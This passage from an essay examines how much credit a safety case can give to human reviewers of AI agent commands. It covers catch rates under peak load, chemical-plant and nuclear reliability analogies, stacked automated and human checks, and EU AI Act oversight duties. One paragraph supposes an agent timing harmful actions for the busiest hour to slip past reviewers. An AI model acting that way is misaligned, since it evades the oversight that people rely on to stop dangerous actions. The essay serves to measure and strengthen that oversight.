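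*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) adapts a Google DeepMind safety case but drops the assumption that a company's existing oversight would work as well against an AI system as against employees. That assumption was not tied to any measurement that could have shown it to be false. The replacement claim is that the checks detect at least a stated number of attempts by a stated kind of adversary, at a false-alarm rate developers can tolerate.

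A safety argument that relies on a human check should use the check's miss rate, meaning the share of bad outputs it fails to catch. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) includes an example in which an AI and a person evaluate tenders together. Their inconsistency rate was 2.8%, below a limit of 5% set in advance, with 95% confidence. This can't substitute for a miss rate, because two evaluators can agree on a bad decision.

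### Counting the check at its lower bound

A cautious rule is to count a human check at the lower confidence bound of its catch rate at peak load. The lower bound guards against a lucky trial result, as it does in the pass marks, and using peak load prevents a company from claiming a catch rate that its reviewers can't sustain on their busiest day. For kinds of error that the trial didn't include, the catch rate counts as zero until someone tests them.

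The table applies this to the invented team's trial. The last column shows the factor by which review reduces the number of bad items that get through, calculated as 1 ÷ (1 − catch rate).

| Basis for the claim | Catch rate | Share of bad items missed | Reduction factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet test, average result | 92% | 8% | 12.5 |
| Typical load, lower bound | 67% | 33% | 3.0 |
| Busy load, lower bound | 63% | 37% | 2.7 |
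| Peak load, lower bound | 27% | 73% | 1.4 |

A company that used the quiet test would claim that its reviewers cut the number of dangerous actions to about a twelfth of what it would otherwise be. The rule would let it claim a cut of 27%, or about 22% if the planted errors covered only 80% of the kinds that really occur.

The peak day comes only once in the four weeks. If the other 19 days were 17 typical and two busy ones, the reviewers would catch about 74% of all bad items over the period. For minor faults that turn up at random, that average is a fairer guide to the total harm than the peak-day figure. It is a poor basis for claims about severe actions if someone can choose when they happen, because an attacker, or an agent trying to get past its reviewers, could wait for the busiest hour.

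The team can also earn more credit by preventing the peak. If it never lets people review more than 1,950 items a day and makes the rest wait, the busy load becomes the peak and the check counts at 63%. The claim might then read:

> On days with no more than 1,950 items, five trained reviewers stop at least 63% of dangerous commands of the three kinds tested, and object to no more than 3% of harmless ones. These figures apply to the current version of the agent and the current review screen. They are based on a trial with 200 planted errors at this load.

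Someone outside the company could check each part of that claim, and would know which changes make it out of date.

### The credit chemical plants give their operators

Chemical engineers face a similar question when a plant relies on an operator to respond to an alarm and prevent an accident. Many use layer of protection analysis, which estimates the risk of an accident to the nearest power of ten. They assign each independent safeguard a probability of failure on demand, the chance that it fails when needed. If a tank would overfill once in ten years without safeguards, the operator fails one time in ten, and an automatic valve fails one time in a hundred, the analyst expects an accident about once in 10,000 years.

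*LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) gives 0.1 as the usual probability that the operator fails, provided the operator has at least 20 minutes to notice the problem, work out the cause and finish the response. Some organisations accept ten or even five minutes if everything happens in the control room. Under ideal conditions Bridges and Clark would expect about 0.05, which analysts normally round up to 0.1. The basic method normally allows no lower figure, though a more detailed analysis will often use 0.01 when the operator has more than 40 minutes.

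Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses similar numbers. HSE's *Control systems* gives 0.1 as typical and 0.01 as the best achievable. The lower figure applies only where a company has taken exceptional care over alarms, instructions and training and keeps monitoring them. For safety-related alarms, *Control systems* also repeats industry guidance that companies should state and verify the workload and performance they claim for operators. Under HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, a company that claims more than a tenfold reduction in risk from an alarm and its operator must treat the pair as a safety instrumented system, which is subject to a separate engineering standard.

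A safety argument should not apply the plant operator's 0.1 probability of failure on demand to a reviewer of AI output. The operator has an alarm and 20 minutes to respond, while the hypothetical team's reviewers have no alarm and less than a minute. Anthropic's testers failed on 86% of the dangerous commands, a probability of failure on demand of 0.86.

The conditions attached to the credit transfer to AI review better than the number does. Bridges and Clark prefer that companies test their operators. They reject the view, which they say some organisations hold, that a written procedure and a training programme are enough to claim 0.1. In their example, each of a plant's 20 operators practises all 130 alarm responses once a year. At ten minutes each, these 2,600 tests take about 430 hours, or 1% of the operators' working time.

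At three chemical plants that tried the drills, however, a supervisor or engineer handed an operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. As Bridges and Clark acknowledge, this did not test whether the operator would have noticed the alarm. That is a large gap when testing people who review an agent's commands, because their job is mostly to notice problems.

Bridges and Clark also set a strict standard of independence. If a person's mistake could start an accident, nobody in that person's workgroup, including the supervisor, counts as a safeguard against it. People who work together come to trust one another and stop looking for each other's mistakes. By that standard, if a developer gives an agent a careless instruction, the developer's approval of the resulting commands doesn't count as a safeguard.

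### Multiplying error rates for stress and time pressure

When engineers have no measurements, they can estimate an error rate with human reliability analysis. Many of its methods start from a basic rate for the task and multiply it for bad conditions. Bridges and Clark list multipliers of up to 20 for fatigue, 10 for a badly managed workload and 2 to 10 for complexity. They think a plant with ideal conditions might see errors in 0.3% of the steps in a start-up procedure, but put the rate at roughly 20% in the 2005 accident at BP's Texas City refinery.

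Such multipliers are a reminder that an error rate measured in good conditions can be far too low, but they are crude. A basic miss rate of 5% becomes 50% with the full multiplier for workload. Also applying the full multiplier for fatigue gives 1,000%, which is impossible, so an analyst has to cap or rescale the result.

*The International HRA Empirical Study*, published by the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2014, is the best test of these methods. It compared their predictions with what trained people did. Fourteen licensed crews handled emergencies in a full-scale nuclear control room simulator in Norway. Without knowing the results, 13 teams of analysts predicted how often the crews would fail. One task was to find and isolate a leaking steam generator. All 14 crews managed it in the basic version, but only seven did when some radiation readings also failed.

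Predictions for the same task varied widely between methods, even though every team had the same detailed description. Some methods predicted too few errors on the hardest tasks, sometimes because the analysts had identified the difficulties but not raised the error rate to match. No method gave consistently cautious predictions, so a regulator can't pick one and assume its estimates are safe. With 14 crews, the study provided little evidence about rare failures, but its evidence on the hard tasks was fairly strong.

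Critics within the process industries also object to the standard credit. Atkinson (2015), in *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms*, writes that analysts often claim 0.1 "without any real justification". Atkinson also tested a questionnaire that industry guidance recommends for rating the usefulness of alarms. Trained operators who saw the same alarms in a simulator agreed little more than they would by chance, with scores of 0.18 and 0.20 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. *Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies give operators no credit at all, while others credit them with reducing risk a hundredfold. HSE warns that one well-known method of human reliability analysis needs expert users and is prone to user error.

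These objections apply mainly to using a number without measuring it. A team that has run its own trial under realistic load doesn't need a multiplier for time pressure, because the trial already included it. The 0.1 failure rate is still useful as a limit on what a team should claim without unusually good evidence. A catch rate above 90% is more than a chemical plant is normally allowed to claim for a trained operator with an alarm and 20 minutes to respond.

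### Two checks in series

Safety cases often combine a human check with an automated one. Suppose an agent produces 20 bad items a week and an automated check misses 11% of them, as Anthropic's classifier did with the testers' dangerous commands. A person then reviews everything the check lets through. The number of bad items that get past both is:

bad items × share the first check misses × (1 − the person's catch rate on those items)

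The first check lets through 20 × 0.11, or 2.2 a week. The table shows what the person adds.

| Person's catch rate | Bad items getting through per week | Per year |
|---|---|---|
| No human check | 2.20 | 114 |
| 90% | 0.22 | 11 |
| 13.6% | 1.90 | 99 |
| 5.2% | 2.09 | 108 |

A company whose safety case assumed that reviewers catch 90% of dangerous actions would expect about 11 a year to get through. If its reviewers performed like Anthropic's testers, about 99 would.

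Even 13.6% is too generous, because it is the testers' catch rate on all the dangerous commands, and a second check only matters for those the first one misses. In the earlier comparison, testers caught only six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, or 5.2%. If the two checks had failed independently, testers would have caught about 16. The last row uses the 5.2% rate, which means the person prevents only about six of the 114 dangerous actions a year.

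Six refusals is a small count, and three more would have raised the rate to nearly 8%. The 95% interval runs from 2.4% to 10.8%, which is still below 13.6%. Chance alone has less than a 1% probability of producing a gap this large between the commands the classifier missed and those it blocked. So the difference is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The lower-bound rule would credit the human check with a 2.4% refusal rate, or about three dangerous actions refused a year.

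The true figure could be even lower for a reviewer who sees only what a working filter lets through. Anthropic calculated the overlap afterwards by comparing two sets of decisions on the same commands. A reviewer placed behind the classifier would see bad items much less often, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors as errors become rarer. If the 20 bad items were among 7,500 a week, the filter would cut the base rate from about 0.27% to 0.03%.

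To measure reviewers' catch rate properly, a team has to plant errors that its automated check is known to miss. If the check misses 11% of bad items, the team would need to run about 540 of them through it to collect 59 that get past. If reviewers then catch all 59, that shows a catch rate above 95% for such errors.

Analysts can also assume too much dependence. In another of the nuclear scenarios, some crews did not start an emergency cooling procedure before the steam generators ran dry, but all of them started it before the reactor core would have been damaged. Most of the analysts had predicted worse, because the usual formula raises the chance of a second failure after a first. NRC suggests that they should have given more weight to the new information crews receive as an emergency develops. Similarly, a reviewer who runs a command on a copy of the project has evidence that the first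 check lacked.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) summarises this as requiring that those people be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

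These duties do not apply yet. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products covered by Annex I, the duties now start on 2 August 2028. According to the law firm Cooley, the amending law is Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026.

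Neither article sets a minimum catch rate or requires anyone to measure one. They describe what an overseer must be able to do, but a reviewer who can override a dangerous command may still approve it. A regulator could still rely on the word "effectively", since a company whose own trial showed a 13.6% catch rate would struggle to call its oversight effective. But the claim might be easier to defend if the company had never run a trial, so the wording may discourage companies from testing their reviewers.

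Technical standards could fill the gap. Data Protection Report (2026) explained in July that the delay gives the EU's standards committee time to publish standards on how providers can comply. These standards could call for a test of reviewers, though the two articles don't require it. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until late 2027, only contracts are likely to settle whether a human fallback is real. A customer could therefore ask for the trial's results and write a minimum catch rate and a maximum daily volume into the contract.

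### Accountability, context and appeal

A defender of human review can reply that it does more than catch errors. Mitchell and colleagues note that policymakers and companies also want it as a way to put ethical priorities into practice and comply with the law. A named person can answer for a decision, and a reviewer may have information about the project or the customer that the system lacks. Someone harmed by a decision can also ask a person to reconsider it.

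These are good reasons to keep people involved even when their catch rate is low, but they support different claims and need their own evidence. If knowing the context helps reviewers stop bad items, it should raise their catch rate in a trial that gives them the context they have at work. For appeals, a company can record how many people appeal, how long a decision takes and how often the outcome changes. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal the refusals described earlier, so the right to appeal corrected few mistakes there. Appeals also come too late for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending a customer database to a stranger.

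Accountability is the hardest to assess, because a signature is easy to produce. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which the reviewer lacks the practical capacity to exercise independent judgment. In such arrangements, a record of a review is weak evidence that the organisation could have stopped the harm. If reviewers have 26 seconds for an item that needs four minutes, holding them responsible for what they miss mainly protects whoever set the workload. The person who decides how many items each reviewer gets should be accountable instead.

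A safety case can include accountability and appeal as separate claims, since they may help people find out who was responsible and obtain a remedy. It should not add them to the catch rate, because they don't immediately reduce the number of dangerous actions that get through. The prospect of blame may make some reviewers more careful, but the trial already measures how careful reviewers are.

### When a result expires

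A trial measures particular people checking a particular system, and either can change within weeks. When Anthropic announced auto mode as the default in August 2026, it compared its own coding agents with OpenAI's, using the versions available on 17 July. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that OpenAI had already updated its automatic reviewer since then, which could change the results.

A new model can change the reviewers' job even if it is about as accurate as the old one. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 AI systems on questions about hospital records, with a rule for sending some answers to a clinician. They chose the rule on one set of cases and tested it unchanged on cases they had held back. Two of the systems answered 72.8% and 72.5% of questions correctly by themselves. To meet the same reliability target, clinicians had to review 39.2% of the first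 system's answers and 29.6% of the second's. A company that switched from the second to the first would give its reviewers about a third more answers to check, and results from testing reviewers at the old workload would no longer apply.

| What changes | Why the old result may not hold | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| A new model | Its faults may be of other kinds or harder to see | Sample its errors, plant new ones to match and repeat the trial |
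| Volume above the tested load | Reviewers have less time per item | Make the extra items wait, or give the check no credit on those days |
| New staff | The result covers only the people tested | Test newcomers before counting their reviews |
| A new screen, or new rules for objecting | Reviewers see different information, or objecting costs them more or less | Repeat the trial at the busiest permitted load |
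| A new or updated automated check | Different errors reach the reviewers | Retest with errors that the new check misses |
| A year without any of these | Reviewers may have grown used to approving, or lost skill | Repeat the trial |

The yearly limit follows nuclear practice. Bridges and Clark report that American rules require power plants to test their operators once a year on abnormal procedures, and that one plant spends about 60 hours per operator on responses to critical alarms, or 3% of the working year. The invented team's full trial took about 15 shifts per reviewer, or closer to 7%. Few teams will repeat that after every software update, so they need a quicker way to tell when a result no longer holds.

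*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests monitoring signs such as the length of the queue, the median review time compared with the time available, and the catch rate for planted faults. It also treats a person who never overrides a machine with a known error rate as not reviewing. This judgment is fair only if the person has seen enough items, which is about 600 if 0.5% of items are bad, by the 3/n rule given earlier.

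The invented team could keep planting errors in its live queue at a tenth of the natural rate, or about 50 every 13 weeks. If its reviewers still catch 78% of errors, they should miss about 11 of the 50. They would miss 17 or more by chance only about 3% of the time, so if they do, the team should suspend the claim until it has repeated the trial. Fewer misses would not prove that the catch rate had held. If it had slipped to 70%, the team would expect 15 misses and would often see fewer than 17. Because most of those 13 weeks are ordinary days, the check would provide almost no evidence about the catch rate during the peak.
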